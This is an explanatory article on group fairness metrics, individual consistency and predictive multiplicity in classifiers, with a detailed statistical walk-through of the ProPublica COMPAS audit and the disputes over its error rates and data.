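# Group fairness metrics for classifiers and the consistency of individual decisions

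## What the metrics measure and what consistent treatment means

Group fairness metrics are statistics that compare how a classifier performs in different demographic groups. A classifier here is any rule that sorts people into two classes, such as defendants who will probably be arrested again and those who probably will not. Courts, prisons, lenders and universities use such rules, and computer scientists have proposed many ways of checking them for discrimination. The usual check compares error rates between groups. If a classifier wrongly flags 20% of the harmless people in one group and 40% in another, there is a problem, while equal percentages seem reassuring.

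Group fairness metrics offer reassurance about how a classifier treats groups. A person affected by a decision may care instead about whether someone similar got the same answer, or whether another equally accurate model would have reversed theirs. A classifier could in principle have equal error rates across groups and still be quite inconsistent in both ways.

### From a score to a confusion table

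Most classifiers work in two steps. A model first turns a person's recorded features, such as age and number of earlier arrests, into a score, often an estimated probability of the outcome. The classifier then flags everyone whose score is at or above a threshold. *Equalised Odds Is Not Equal Individual Odds* (Small, Sokol and colleagues, 2024) compares this to a school exam, where answers add up to a grade and a pass mark determines who passes.

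The threshold depends on how much weight each kind of error is given. *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction* (Cooper, Lee and colleagues, 2023) gives the standard formula, $C_{01}/(C_{01}+C_{10})$, where $C_{01}$ is the weight of a false alarm and $C_{10}$ is the weight of a miss. If the weights are equal, the threshold is one half. If a miss has three times the weight of a false alarm, the threshold drops to one quarter, and the classifier flags many people who probably won't have the outcome.

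In an invented example, a classifier has made decisions about 100 people in group A and 100 in group B, and their outcomes are now known. A confusion table for each group shows how many people had each combination of decision and outcome.

| Group A | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had the outcome | 35 | 15 | 50 |
| Did not have it | 10 | 40 | 50 |

| Group B | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
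|---|---|---|---|
| Had the outcome | 14 | 6 | 20 |
| Did not have it | 16 | 64 | 80 |

The base rate is the share of a group that has the outcome, which is 50% in A and 20% in B. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of people without the outcome who are flagged, which is 20% in both groups (10 of 50 in A and 16 of 80 in B). The false negative rate (FNR) is the share of people with the outcome who are missed, which is 30% in both groups (15 of 50 in A and 6 of 20 in B). Some authors instead report the true positive rate (TPR), which is 100% minus the FNR, so the gap between groups is the same size for both rates.

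This classifier therefore satisfies equalised odds, the requirement that both error rates match across groups. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, introduced it as a condition of independence: once the true outcome is fixed, group membership should carry no further information about the prediction. With $\hat Y$ for the prediction, $Y$ for the outcome and $G$ for the group, that means

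$$\Pr(\hat Y=1 \mid G=A,\, Y=y) = \Pr(\hat Y=1 \mid G=B,\, Y=y) \quad \text{for } y = 0 \text{ and } y = 1.$$

The condition for $y=0$ equalises false positive rates, and the condition for $y=1$ equalises true positive rates. Equal opportunity is a weaker criterion that requires only one of these equalities.

The same tables fail other metrics. Statistical parity, also called demographic parity, requires the classifier to flag the same share of each group, whatever the outcomes. Here it flags 45 people in A and 30 in B. Predictive parity requires a flag to be right equally often in each group. In A, 35 of the 45 flagged people had the outcome, about 78%; in B, 14 of 30 did, about 47%. (Some authors ask for more. *A Moral Framework for Understanding of Fair ML through Economic Models* (2018) defines predictive value parity so that non-flags must be right equally often as well. In the example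 they are right 73% of the time in A and 91% in B.)

Much of the case for equalised odds grew out of dissatisfaction with statistical parity. An employer can satisfy statistical parity by choosing carefully among applicants from one group and carelessly among applicants from the other, as long as the two acceptance rates match. Where base rates differ, statistical parity also rules out a perfect predictor, because such a predictor flags a larger share of one group than of the other. Hardt and colleagues point out that equalised odds always permits the perfect predictor, since its error rates are zero in every group. Real predictors are imperfect, and equalised odds requires their false positive rates and false negative rates to be equal across groups.

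### How large a gap is

Exact equality almost never occurs in real data, so auditors report a gap and decide whether it is small. In the table, group A is the same as above, and the mistakes in group B vary. The last three columns show common ways of reducing the two gaps to one number, in percentage points.

| Mistakes in group B | FPR, A and B | FNR, A and B | Larger gap | Mean gap | Signed average |
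|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 false alarms, 6 misses | 20% and 20% | 30% and 30% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 18 false alarms, 7 misses | 20% and 22.5% | 30% and 35% | 5 | 3.75 | −1.25 |
| 32 false alarms, 10 misses | 20% and 40% | 30% and 50% | 20 | 20 | 0 |

Equalised odds holds exactly in the top row, nearly in the middle row and not at all in the bottom row. *Common fairness metrics*, in the documentation of the open-source toolkit Fairlearn, measures the violation as the larger of the absolute TPR and FPR differences, though Fairlearn also offers the mean. Singh and Castillo (2026) also use the larger difference in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*. Long, Hsu and colleagues (2023) instead use the mean, which they call Mean EO, in *Arbitrariness Lies Beyond the Fairness-Accuracy Frontier*.

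To compute the signed average, AIF360, another open-source toolkit, subtracts one group's FPR and TPR from the other's and averages the two differences without taking absolute values. Its documentation describes a value of 0 as equality of odds. But in the bottom row, group B has twice the false positive rate of group A and a much higher miss rate, and the signed average is exactly 0 because the FPR difference of +20 points cancels the TPR difference of −20. A reader who sees a very small "average odds difference" therefore needs to know whether it averages signed or absolute differences.

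Near-satisfaction means a gap above zero but within a stated tolerance, which someone has to choose. With a tolerance of 5 points, the middle row passes on both the larger gap and the mean gap. With a tolerance of 4 points, it passes on the mean gap but fails on the larger one. Small samples also make the result less stable. Only 20 members of group B had the outcome, so one more miss raises the group's FNR by 5 points, as much as the larger tolerance. Adding groups can also turn a pass into a fail, because with more than two groups the usual practice is to report the difference between the highest and lowest rates, and an extra group can only widen that difference or leave it unchanged.

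Published work does not agree on how large a gap is acceptable. Long and colleagues use a limit of 0.1 (ten percentage points) on Mean EO in one of their examples. Singh and Castillo use a relative standard, keeping the models whose gap is within 5% of the smallest their search can reach. Other analysts use ratios, which can give a different impression. Error rates of 1% and 2% are one percentage point apart, but the second is double the first. In *Analyzing the Relationship Between Difference and Ratio-Based Fairness Metrics*, Yeh, Metevier and colleagues examine how the two kinds of metric relate. The best-known ratio standard is the "four-fifths rule", under which the lowest group's selection rate should be at least 80% of the highest group's. The Fairlearn project warns against treating it as a general pass mark. The rule comes from United States employment law, where a violation is only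 preliminary evidence of discrimination.

All these metrics depend only on the joint statistics of prediction, outcome and group. Hardt and colleagues call such measures "oblivious". For individuals, this property matters more than the choice of metric. The classifier in the first pair of tables wrongly flagged 16 of the 80 people in group B who did not have the outcome. If it had wrongly flagged a different 16 of them, every number in the table would be the same. Hardt and colleagues count obliviousness partly as a practical strength, since outsiders can often see a tool's scores but not its workings. It also means that an auditor interested in consistency has to measure it separately.

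### Similar people, similar decisions

The older idea of consistent treatment compares two people under one classifier. *Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011) proposed that any two people who are similar with respect to the task should be treated similarly. The literature mostly calls this individual fairness, but "similarity-based fairness" is more exact because decisions can also be consistent for individuals in another sense.

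Their formal version allows the classifier to use chance. Let $M(x)$ be the probabilities with which person $x$ receives each possible decision. Let $d(x,y)$ be a number from 0 to 1 for how different persons $x$ and $y$ are for the purpose at hand, and let $D$ measure how different two sets of probabilities are. The classifier is fair in this sense if, for every pair of people,

$$D(M(x), M(y)) \le d(x,y).$$

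Mathematicians call this a Lipschitz condition. The treatment of two people may differ by no more than the people themselves do. With two possible decisions and the simplest choice of $D$, the left side is the difference between the two people's chances of a flag. If two defendants are 0.1 apart and one has a 60% chance of a flag, the other's chance must be between 50% and 70%.

An ordinary threshold easily breaks the condition. It always flags someone just above it and never flags someone just below it, so $D$ equals 1 for that pair, and the condition holds only if the two count as completely different people. Small and colleagues discuss this as the threshold effect. They write the condition for scores as well as decisions, with a constant $L$ that limits how much two people's scores may differ relative to the difference between the people. They note that a score can meet the condition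 even when the decision based on it does not.

The harder problem is supplying the measure $d$. Dwork and colleagues say that justifying access to such a measure is among the most challenging parts of their framework. They imagine a regulator imposing one or a civil rights organisation proposing one, with the measure public and open to revision. Differences are hard to measure even for simple features. Small and colleagues ask how different a married person is from an unmarried one, all else equal. The answer might be "hardly" for many predictions, but it is "very" when predicting whether someone has children. Hardt and colleagues gave this difficulty as a reason to base a criterion on recorded outcomes instead.

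The condition also doesn't guarantee that a classifier is useful, since one that gives everyone the same probabilities satisfies it for any choice of $d$. Dwork and colleagues therefore treat the condition as a constraint and look for the most useful classifier that satisfies it.

### The same person under different models

Consistency in the other sense compares one person's decisions across several models. Cooper and colleagues describe a trained classifier as a deterministic mapping, which gives the same decision whenever it receives the same features. Some methods for equalising error rates are an exception because they deliberately randomise some decisions. With a deterministic classifier, a defendant who asked for the assessment to be rerun would get the same answer and might take this as proof that the decision was reliable. Instability becomes visible only when someone trains or selects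 another model that the institution could equally well have used.

There are usually many models that perform about equally well on a task but make different decisions about some people. *Allocation Multiplicity* (2025) traces them to noise in the data, randomness in training, and development choices such as how to frame the problem, which features to include and what type of model to fit. Changing only the random seed, the arbitrary number that starts a training run, can change the decisions some people receive.

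Researchers describe the collection of good models with a term borrowed from Akira Kurosawa's film *Rashomon*, in which witnesses give credible and incompatible accounts of one crime. The Rashomon set contains every model of a given type whose error is within a chosen margin of the best. If $L(h)$ is the share of people about whom model $h$ is wrong, $h^*$ is the best model of that type and $\epsilon$ is the margin, the set consists of all $h$ with

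$$L(h) \le L(h^*) + \epsilon.$$

Suppose the best model is wrong about 320 people in 1,000. With $\epsilon = 0.01$, every model of the same type that is wrong about 330 or fewer belongs to the set. *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2025) gives 1–3% of accuracy as a typical margin.

In *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*, Marx, Calmon and Ustun (2019) include slightly worse models because error on past data only estimates error on future cases. A model that trails by half a point in training may do better in deployment, so a small difference is a poor reason to exclude it. They suggest a margin wide enough that the set probably includes the model that will do best in deployment. The margin is still a choice, as the fairness tolerance was, and so is the type of model. In *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019), the pool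 can be as narrow as decision trees of one depth or broad enough to mix several kinds of model.

Two models in the set can weigh the evidence differently and still decide every case alike. A problem exhibits predictive multiplicity when similarly accurate models give some people conflicting predictions. Models can also yield conflicting explanations, which *Systemizing Multiplicity* (2025), a review of the field, counts as a separate form of multiplicity. Marx and colleagues illustrate predictive multiplicity with 100 cases described by two yes-or-no features. The outcome occurs when exactly one feature is present, and each of the four combinations covers 25 cases. No linear rule, meaning one that adds up weighted features and applies a threshold, can classify every case correctly. The best linear rules misclassify 25 cases, which makes them 75% accurate. Four different rules achieve this,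 and each misclassifies a different combination. Any two of them disagree about 50 cases, and there is no case on which all four agree.

Marx and colleagues derive two measures from this. Ambiguity is the share of people who receive conflicting predictions from at least two models in the set, here 100%. Discrepancy is the largest share of decisions that could change if the institution replaced its current model with one other model from the set, here 50%. Long and colleagues use the definition of ambiguity given here, which counts conflicts between any two models, while Marx and colleagues count conflicts with a baseline model. For yes-or-no decisions, both definitions give the same result if the baseline belongs to the set, because when two models disagree about someone, one of them must disagree with the baseline.

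If the ratio of group A to group B in this example is the same in all four combinations, each of the four rules has identical error rates in both groups and so satisfies equalised odds exactly. But every person's decision still depends on which rule the institution happened to pick.

### Measuring how often models agree

Ambiguity is a blunt measure. It counts a person as affected if one model in a hundred dissents, and it can only rise as researchers add models to the comparison. Cooper and colleagues proposed a graded measure, self-consistency, which is the probability that two models drawn from the same training process give one person the same decision. They estimate it by bootstrapping. From one training set they draw many resampled versions, train a model on each, and let all the models decide the same held-back cases. If $B$ models decide a person's case, $B_0$ of them against a flag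 and $B_1$ for one, that person's self-consistency is

$$1 - \frac{2B_0B_1}{B(B-1)}.$$

The denominator is the number of ways to draw two different models in order. The numerator is the number of those draws in which the two models disagree. Any two models that disagree are counted twice, because either can be drawn first.

Cooper and colleagues typically train 101 models, so the denominator is 101 × 100 = 10,100. If the models split 51 to 50 on a person, there are 2 × 51 × 50 = 5,100 disagreeing draws, and self-consistency is 1 − 5,100/10,100, or about 0.495, the lowest possible value with 101 models. This minimum is slightly below one half because a model is never paired with itself, and it approaches one half as the number of models grows. A split of 83 to 18 gives 2,988 disagreeing draws and a self-consistency of about 0.70.

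The scale therefore runs from about 0.5 to 1. A value of 0.70 means that 82% of the models agree on the decision, which is further from an even split than the number may suggest. Still, about 18% would have decided the other way, which is a lot if the decision is whether someone waits for trial in jail. If only one of 101 models decides differently, the value is 0.98, whereas ambiguity would count that person in full.

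Self-consistency does not depend on the true outcome, so its value is 1 even if every model makes the same wrong prediction about a person. The original definition also does not require the models to be equally accurate, since it uses whatever models the training process produces. Singh and Castillo extend the formula to any finite set of models, including one drawn from a Rashomon set. Long and colleagues hold the training data fixed, vary the random seed and keep the models whose loss stays under a limit. Figures from studies that assemble their models differently are not directly comparable, even when the metrics have the same name.

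All of these concern "decision stability", a convenient term for the extent to which one person's decision stays the same across equally defensible models or equally defensible ways of running one model. Decision stability does not guarantee similarity-based fairness, nor does similarity-based fairness guarantee decision stability. Deciding every case by coin toss satisfies the Lipschitz condition perfectly because everyone has the same chance of each outcome, but a person's result can change from toss to toss. A hundred models that share one sharp threshold give each person the same decision every time, but they give opposite decisions to nearly identical people on either side of the threshold.

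### The COMPAS score and the COMPAS data

Much of the evidence comes from Broward County, Florida. The name COMPAS refers to both a commercial risk score used there and a dataset that ProPublica, an investigative newsroom, built to audit it. The score is produced by Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions, a tool made by the company Northpointe. It rates a defendant's risk of reoffending from 1 to 10, with 1 to 4 labelled low, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high. ProPublica reported that the score draws on 137 questions and that Northpointe keeps the exact calculation secret. According to ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, the reporters obtained the scores of 18,610 people assessed in 2013 and 2014, kept the 11,757 assessed before trial, and matched them by name and date of birth to public criminal records. The part of the dataset used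 to compare error rates by race covers 7,214 people and counts a new arrest within two years as recidivism. ProPublica found wrong matches in 3.75% of a random sample of 400 cases, and Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, reports an important error in how the newsroom put together the two-year files. Researchers have since trained many models of their own on this data. Results about how often those models contradict one another apply to the data and the training method, not to the commercial score that the county's judges saw.

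## The audit of COMPAS and the dispute over its error rates

ProPublica audited the COMPAS scores that Broward County's judges saw. In this observational study, reporters collected scores the sheriff's office already held, looked up each defendant's later arrests and compared the tool's errors by race. In May 2016 they reported that, among defendants with no new arrest, COMPAS had wrongly flagged 45% of Black defendants and 23% of white defendants. Among those who were re-arrested, it had failed to flag 28% of Black defendants and 48% of white defendants.

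The tool's maker and a group of criminologists denied that these figures showed bias, and other researchers later found serious faults in the data. Most of the objections barely change the two gaps that ProPublica reported, but several do more to weaken other claims made by each side.

### The sample and the error rates

ProPublica chose Broward County because it is large, uses COMPAS mainly to decide who goes free before trial, and is in a state with strong open-records laws. The reporters downloaded about 80,000 criminal records, which ran to 1 April 2016. They linked a score to a case if the arrest or charge fell within 30 days of the assessment, and dropped people for whom they found no case. They defined recidivism as a new offence that led to a jail booking within two years, excluding traffic tickets, arrests for missing a court hearing, and charges for crimes that predated the assessment.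 They took the two-year window from Northpointe's guide for practitioners, which describes the score as a prediction of a new misdemeanour or felony in that period.

Calculating error rates requires a yes-or-no prediction, but COMPAS produces a score from 1 to 10. ProPublica flagged everyone who scored 5 or more, which combined the medium and high labels. It chose this cutoff because, according to the same guide, medium and high scores "garner more interest from supervision agencies" than low ones. The error rates therefore describe a rule that the auditors created and no judge had to follow. A judge could release someone with a 7 or detain someone with a 3.

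| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| No new arrest, score 1–4 | 990 | 1,139 |
| No new arrest, score 5–10 | 805 | 349 |
| New arrest, score 1–4 | 532 | 461 |
| New arrest, score 5–10 | 1,369 | 505 |
| FPR | 44.8% | 23.5% |
| FNR | 28.0% | 47.7% |

The gaps are 21 points on the FPR and 20 points on the FNR, so COMPAS is far from satisfying equalised odds. Chance cannot explain gaps this large, since the sampling error on the FPR gap is only about three points either way. The 3.75% of wrong matches between scores and criminal records cannot explain them either. These errors would inflate the FPR gap most if every wrong match among Black defendants had turned a correct flag into an apparent false alarm and every wrong match among white defendants had hidden a real false alarm. Even then, the true FPRs would be about 40% for Black defendants and 28% for white defendants.

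COMPAS also produces a score for violent crime, which showed a similar pattern. The FPR was 38% for Black defendants and 18% for white defendants. Only about a fifth of the people with a medium or high violence score were later arrested for a violent offence.

### Two denominators

Northpointe answered with a 37-page critique by Dieterich, Mendoza and Brennan. According to ProPublica's *Technical Response to Northpointe*, their main complaint was that ProPublica had confused two kinds of error. The FPR is the share of people without a new arrest who were flagged, whereas Northpointe wanted to measure the share of flagged people who had no new arrest.

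By ProPublica's counts, 37% of flagged Black defendants and 41% of flagged white defendants had no new arrest. Among defendants with low scores, 35% of the Black group and 29% of the white group had a new arrest. By this measure, COMPAS comes close to predictive parity, and its flags were slightly more reliable for Black defendants than for white defendants. The company, as quoted by ProPublica, said the inaccurate predictions that ProPublica had highlighted were of "no practical use to a practitioner in a criminal justice agency". This objection has some merit, because a judge setting bail knows the score but not the outcome, so the reliability of a flag is the statistic relevant to the judge's decision.

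Northpointe also called the FPR gap "a natural consequence of using unbiased scoring rules" on groups with different distributions of scores. COMPAS flagged 2,174 of the 3,696 Black defendants, and 37% of those flags were wrong, which makes 805 false alarms. It flagged 854 of the 2,454 white defendants, and 41% of those flags were wrong, which makes 349. The FPR was therefore 45% for Black defendants (805 of the 1,795 without a new arrest) and 23% for white defendants (349 of 1,488). Each flag on a Black defendant was a little more likely to be right, but COMPAS flagged so many more Black defendants that their FPR was nearly twice as high. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2016) sets out the algebra of this conflict, which arises when an imperfect tool is used on groups with different base rates.

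The explanation correctly shows that a tool can produce a gap in error rates without treating any given score differently by race. But the gap remains, and the defendants it disadvantages may still have a valid complaint.

Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp, in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses* (2016), made the fullest case for the tool from outside the company. Lowenkamp worked for the administrative office of the federal courts. The three said they were not advocating COMPAS or the use of risk scores at sentencing. They took 5,278 Black and white defendants from ProPublica's data and applied the standards psychologists use to evaluate educational and psychological tests. Under those standards, a test is biased if the same score corresponds to different outcomes in different groups. A score without such differences is called calibrated across groups.

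Re-arrest rates at each COMPAS score level were fairly similar for white and Black defendants: 29% and 35% for low scores, 53% and 56% for medium scores, and 73% and 75% for high scores. The tool also ranked people about equally well within each race. In a random pair of one re-arrested defendant and one with no new arrest, the re-arrested defendant had the higher score about 69% of the time among white defendants and 70% among Black defendants, where guessing would give 50%. In a regression that included the score, race did not improve the prediction of re-arrest by a statistically significant amount.

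Flores and colleagues concluded that there was no evidence of racial bias. However, they set no tolerance for "roughly the same likelihood" of re-arrest, and the six-point difference among low-scoring defendants would have exceeded a five-point tolerance. The published article also contains two tables of error rates that are missing from an earlier draft, and the first reproduces ProPublica's finding. The FPR is 42% for Black defendants and 22% for white defendants, and the FNR is 28% and 50%, respectively.

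ProPublica replied to the company twice, once for general readers and once on the statistics (*July 2016 Archive*, 2016). The reporters did not dispute that COMPAS approximately satisfied predictive parity, which their own table had already shown. They argued that this measure suits the people who use the tool better than the people it scores. COMPAS had flagged 59% of Black defendants as higher risk, though 51% had a new arrest, and 35% of white defendants, though 39% did. It had therefore flagged too many Black defendants and too few white defendants. Andrew Gelman, a statistician at Columbia University, told ProPublica that such a system might be unbiased from the sentencer's perspective and still be biased from the defendant's.

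Both replies contain a mistake caused by mixing up denominators. The general reply gives 45% as the share of higher-risk Black defendants whom the tool misclassified. That share is 37%, while 45% is the share of Black defendants without a new arrest whom the tool misclassified. The technical reply says that a white defendant with a higher score is more likely to reoffend than a Black defendant with one, which contradicts ProPublica's figures of 59% for white defendants and 63% for Black defendants. That claim relied on likelihood ratios, which were 2.23 for white defendants and 1.61 for Black defendants. A likelihood ratio measures how much a higher score multiplies the odds of re-arrest. Black defendants started at odds of about 1.06 to 1, and multiplying by 1.61 gives 1.70, or a 63% chance. White defendants started at 0.65, and multiplying by 2.23 gives 1.45, or 59%. A higher score raised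 the odds by a larger factor for white defendants, but their risk was still slightly lower because they started from lower odds.

### The cut and the choice of defendants

Northpointe objected that counting medium scores as flags inflates the FPR. Flores and colleagues also argued that COMPAS estimates probabilities in three bands, so an auditor who reduces them to two should try grouping medium scores with high ones and then with low ones.

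Raising the cutoff lowers the FPR for both groups. If only scores of 8 to 10 count as flags, Flores and colleagues get an FPR of 14% for Black defendants and 5% for white defendants, with FNRs of 62% and 80%. The FPR gap falls from 20 points to 9, but the ratio between the groups rises from about two to about three. ProPublica had run the same check on its larger sample and found FPRs of 16% for Black defendants and 5% for white defendants. The size of the disparity therefore depends on the cutoff and on whether it is measured as a difference or a ratio, but the FPR is higher for Black defendants at both cutoffs.

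ProPublica's comparison of flags with re-arrests depends more on the choice of cutoff. At the higher cutoff, COMPAS flags 27% of Black defendants and 11% of white defendants in the Flores sample, where 52% and 39% were re-arrested. Flags then fall far below re-arrests in both groups, so COMPAS no longer overestimates re-arrests for Black defendants while underestimating them for white defendants.

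Flores and colleagues also argued that ProPublica had tested the wrong people. Northpointe developed the recidivism scales for people under supervision after their cases had ended, such as probationers, but ProPublica left those people out and kept defendants awaiting trial. It also excluded arrests for failure to appear in court, one of the main outcomes that pretrial tools are meant to predict. The reporters answered that the county used the score primarily for pretrial release decisions. That seems a sufficient answer, because an audit of a deployed tool has to test it on the people it is used on. If the scales do not suit people awaiting trial, the problem is the county's use of them. Still, the error rates among Broward's pretrial defendants may not hold for probationers.

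### The two-year error

Both sides missed the worst fault in the data. Barenstein, an economist at the Federal Trade Commission working independently of the agency, found it three years later by plotting defendants according to their COMPAS screening date.

ProPublica's criminal records ended on 1 April 2016, so people screened after 1 April 2014 had less than two years of follow-up and should have been left out of the two-year file. ProPublica removed those with no new arrest but kept the 998 who were arrested again within two years. As a result, the file holds 3,251 two-year recidivists instead of 2,253, an excess of 44%, and the overall base rate is 45.1% instead of 36.2%. Barenstein found the rate too high at each of the ten COMPAS scores.

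The table gives the consequences by race. The shares flagged in the corrected file follow from Barenstein's rates.

| | Black, original | Black, corrected | White, original | White, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Had a new arrest | 51% | 43% | 39% | 30% |
| Flagged | 59% | 57% | 35% | 32% |
| FPR | 44.8% | 44.8% | 23.5% | 23.5% |
| FNR | 28.0% | 27.9% | 47.7% | 48.8% |
| Flags followed by an arrest | 63% | 55% | 59% | 49% |
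| Low scores with no new arrest | 65% | 73% | 71% | 78% |

The error did not affect the FPR, which is calculated only from people without a new arrest, because it added no such people. It could have changed the FNR, but the 998 extra recidivists had scores similar to those of the others. COMPAS had flagged 62% of them, compared with 63% of the recidivists who belonged in the file. ProPublica's central finding therefore still holds after its largest mistake is corrected.

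Correcting the file does change the statistics that Northpointe and Flores and colleagues preferred. Among white defendants who were flagged, the flag was right for about half, not three in five as the original file suggested. The difference between the races in how often a flag was right grows from about four percentage points to about six, so COMPAS satisfies predictive parity somewhat less closely than its defenders believed. Barenstein notes that both replies to ProPublica used the faulty file without spotting the problem.

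The corrected file also weakens ProPublica's argument about over- and underestimation. COMPAS still flags many more Black defendants than were arrested again, but it no longer flags too few white defendants: 32% were flagged and 30% were arrested again. ProPublica had written that the most likely mistake for a white defendant was a wrongly low score. The corrected counts for white defendants are 349 false alarms and about 314 misses, so their most likely mistake, too, was a false alarm.

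Other defects are smaller or harder to measure. ProPublica dropped the last 756 people in its list from the two-year file for no stated reason, and it excluded 719 for whom it could find no usable case or arrest information. Barenstein kept both exclusions so that the corrected file would be comparable with the original. The records come from Florida, and it is unclear whether a defendant who moved away and was arrested elsewhere would appear as a recidivist. ProPublica also calculated ages as of April 2016 instead of the screening date, which makes defendants look older than they were when COMPAS scored them. This does not affect error rates by race, but it does affect any analysis that uses age as an input.

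### Arrest as a stand-in for offending

Even if the COMPAS data had been assembled perfectly, it would still record arrests rather than crimes. Bao, Zhou and colleagues, in *It's COMPASlicated* (2021), regard this as one of several reasons not to treat the data as ground truth. Crime goes largely unobserved, and police do not patrol or arrest evenly. Bao and colleagues also cite work by Fogliato and others that found racial differences in arrests for violent crime, which some researchers had proposed as an unbiased measure of offending. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022), a survey of the data used in this kind of research, describes the general problem as a disconnect between what researchers aim to measure and what they observe, which is most troublesome when it is larger for one group than for another.

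This criticism, unlike the others, implies that the true error-rate gap may differ from the reported one by an unknown amount. Suppose that 200 of the 1,488 white defendants without a new arrest had in fact reoffended, and that COMPAS had flagged half of them, about the share it flagged among re-arrested white defendants. Then 100 of the 349 apparent false alarms would have been correct, the FPR for white defendants would have been 249 out of 1,288, or 19%, and the gap would have been wider than ProPublica reported. Undetected offending among Black defendants would probably lower their FPR as well and narrow the gap. No one can tell from arrest records which effect is larger. Bao and colleagues mention that other fields have tried to improve on such records, for example with surveys in which people report their own offences.

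Calibration has the same weakness. Flores and colleagues find that a score of 8 corresponds to about the same chance of arrest for Black and white defendants. If police arrest Black residents more readily for the same conduct, a score can be well calibrated to arrests and still overstate how often Black defendants offend. The score's inputs raise a similar worry. Bao and colleagues quote Sandra Mayson, a former public defender in New Orleans, who recalled that she could infer little from a Black man's three past arrests there, because police arrested Black men "all the time for trivial things", whereas the same record on a white man looked like a bad sign.

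Detention adds a further distortion because a defendant in jail has little chance to be arrested again, so the outcome is informative only for people who spent time free. ProPublica accounted for time in custody, but that does not make the released defendants representative of everyone COMPAS scored. If judges mostly detained high scorers, the data omits some people whom COMPAS flagged but who would not have been arrested again, so the measured FPR is lower than it would be if judges had released everyone. The effect on the racial gap depends on whether judges responded to the scores the same way for both groups. Bao and colleagues cite studies suggesting that judges depart from such recommendations more often for Black defendants.

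They conclude that the COMPAS data makes a poor benchmark, and that researchers who report a fairer algorithm on it have shown little about fairness in a courtroom. The warning applies less to work on decision stability, because researchers can count how many defendants two models disagree about without knowing who reoffended. But they need the reoffending labels to establish that the two models are equally accurate, or that their error rates are nearly equal across groups.

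### Comparing similar defendants

The error tables compare groups. ProPublica came closest to comparing similar people in a regression on 6,172 defendants. It estimated the chance of a medium or high score from race, sex, age band, number of prior offences, seriousness of the charge and whether the person had a new arrest within two years. ProPublica reported that Black defendants were 45% more likely than white defendants to get such a score when the other factors were equal. For a man between 25 and 45 who faces a felony charge, with no priors and no later arrest, the coefficients give an estimated chance of about 18% if he is white and 26% if he is Black.

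Flores and colleagues found it odd that the regression used a later arrest to explain an earlier score, and they thought a higher average score for Black defendants was to be expected given their higher re-arrest rate. ProPublica replied that the regression was meant to test for a link between race and score that the other factors, including later arrests, could not account for, and was not meant to predict anything.

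The treatment of age is a weaker point of ProPublica's model. Defendants under 25 were 2.5 times as likely to get a higher score as those in middle age, which made age the strongest factor in the model. Yet the model sorts everyone into just three age bands, using ages that ProPublica calculated as of 2016. If Black defendants were younger than white defendants within a band, part of the 45% is an effect of age. A finer model could reduce that problem but not remove it, because outsiders do not know how COMPAS uses age or anything else.

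Before the story ran, Northpointe gave ProPublica the basics of its otherwise secret formula, which included education and employment. The number of inputs is also disputed. A journal article in January 2018 referred to 137 of them. The company, by then trading as equivant, objected in its *Official Response to Science Advances* that most of the 137 items record a person's needs and do not enter the risk score.

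The secrecy of COMPAS makes apparent inconsistencies in its scores hard to interpret. Barenstein reports that researchers who tried to reconstruct the score noticed some defendants with long records and low scores, and others with high scores, no priors and a non-violent charge. These look like failures to treat similar people similarly, but they could also come from gaps in ProPublica's criminal histories, as the researchers suspected for the second group, or from questionnaire answers missing from the data. Without the formula and all the inputs, neither a defendant nor an auditor can tell whether a score is arbitrary or correctly calculated.

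### One score for each defendant

Better records and a published formula would allow a proper check of similarity-based fairness, once someone had decided which differences between defendants matter. They would not be enough to measure decision stability, because the error tables contain only one score from one tool for each defendant. The 805 Black defendants whom COMPAS flagged and who had no new arrest might have received the same flag from any competently built alternative, or many of them might have received a low score from an equally accurate tool. ProPublica's counts would be the same in both cases, as would the calibration figures that Flores and colleagues reported, because both are calculated within groups.

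The full file of 11,757 defendants includes 688 people with more than one screening date, and Barenstein notes that ProPublica kept a single date for each of them. Using all the dates would not test whether individual scores are stable. People get older and may acquire new charges between screenings, so a changed score could result from applying the same formula properly to new facts. A test of stability needs a second model, of similar accuracy, that scores the same person on the same facts. Bao and colleagues point out that choices made while preparing the data, such as whether to count convictions for conduct that is no longer a crime, can help determine which of several equally accurate models an institution ends up with.

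## Proofs that some group metrics conflict

In Broward County, COMPAS came close to predictive parity but missed equalised odds by about 20 points. Northpointe could not have removed that gap entirely while keeping its flags equally reliable for both races. When base rates differ between groups, no classifier that catches some true cases and raises some false alarms can satisfy both criteria exactly. Several metrics can still hold approximately, and whether they do depends largely on how much difference between groups is tolerated.

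### An identity from the confusion table

Take a group of $N$ people with base rate $p$. Of these, $pN$ have the outcome, and the classifier flags a share $1-\text{FNR}$ of them, which makes $pN(1-\text{FNR})$ correct flags. Let PPV, the positive predictive value, be the share of flagged people who have the outcome. Each correct flag then comes with $(1-\text{PPV})/\text{PPV}$ false alarms on average. Multiplying the two gives the number of false alarms, and dividing by $(1-p)N$, the number of people without the outcome, gives the false positive rate:

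$$\text{FPR} = \frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{1-\text{PPV}}{\text{PPV}}\cdot(1-\text{FNR}).$$

Alexandra Chouldechova used this identity in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* to explain the COMPAS dispute. The table applies the identity to ProPublica's original counts.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate, $p$ | 51.4% | 39.4% |
| Odds of a new arrest, $p/(1-p)$ | 1.059 | 0.649 |
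| PPV | 63.0% | 59.1% |
| False alarms per correct flag | 0.588 | 0.691 |
| Share of re-arrested defendants flagged | 0.720 | 0.523 |
| Product, which is the FPR | 44.8% | 23.5% |

The products match the observed rates because the identity is only arithmetic. It is useful for separating the causes of the gap. The FPR for Black defendants is 1.91 times the FPR for white defendants. This ratio is the product of three factors: 1.63 from the difference in base rates, 1.38 from the difference in FNR, and 0.85 from the slightly more reliable flags for Black defendants.

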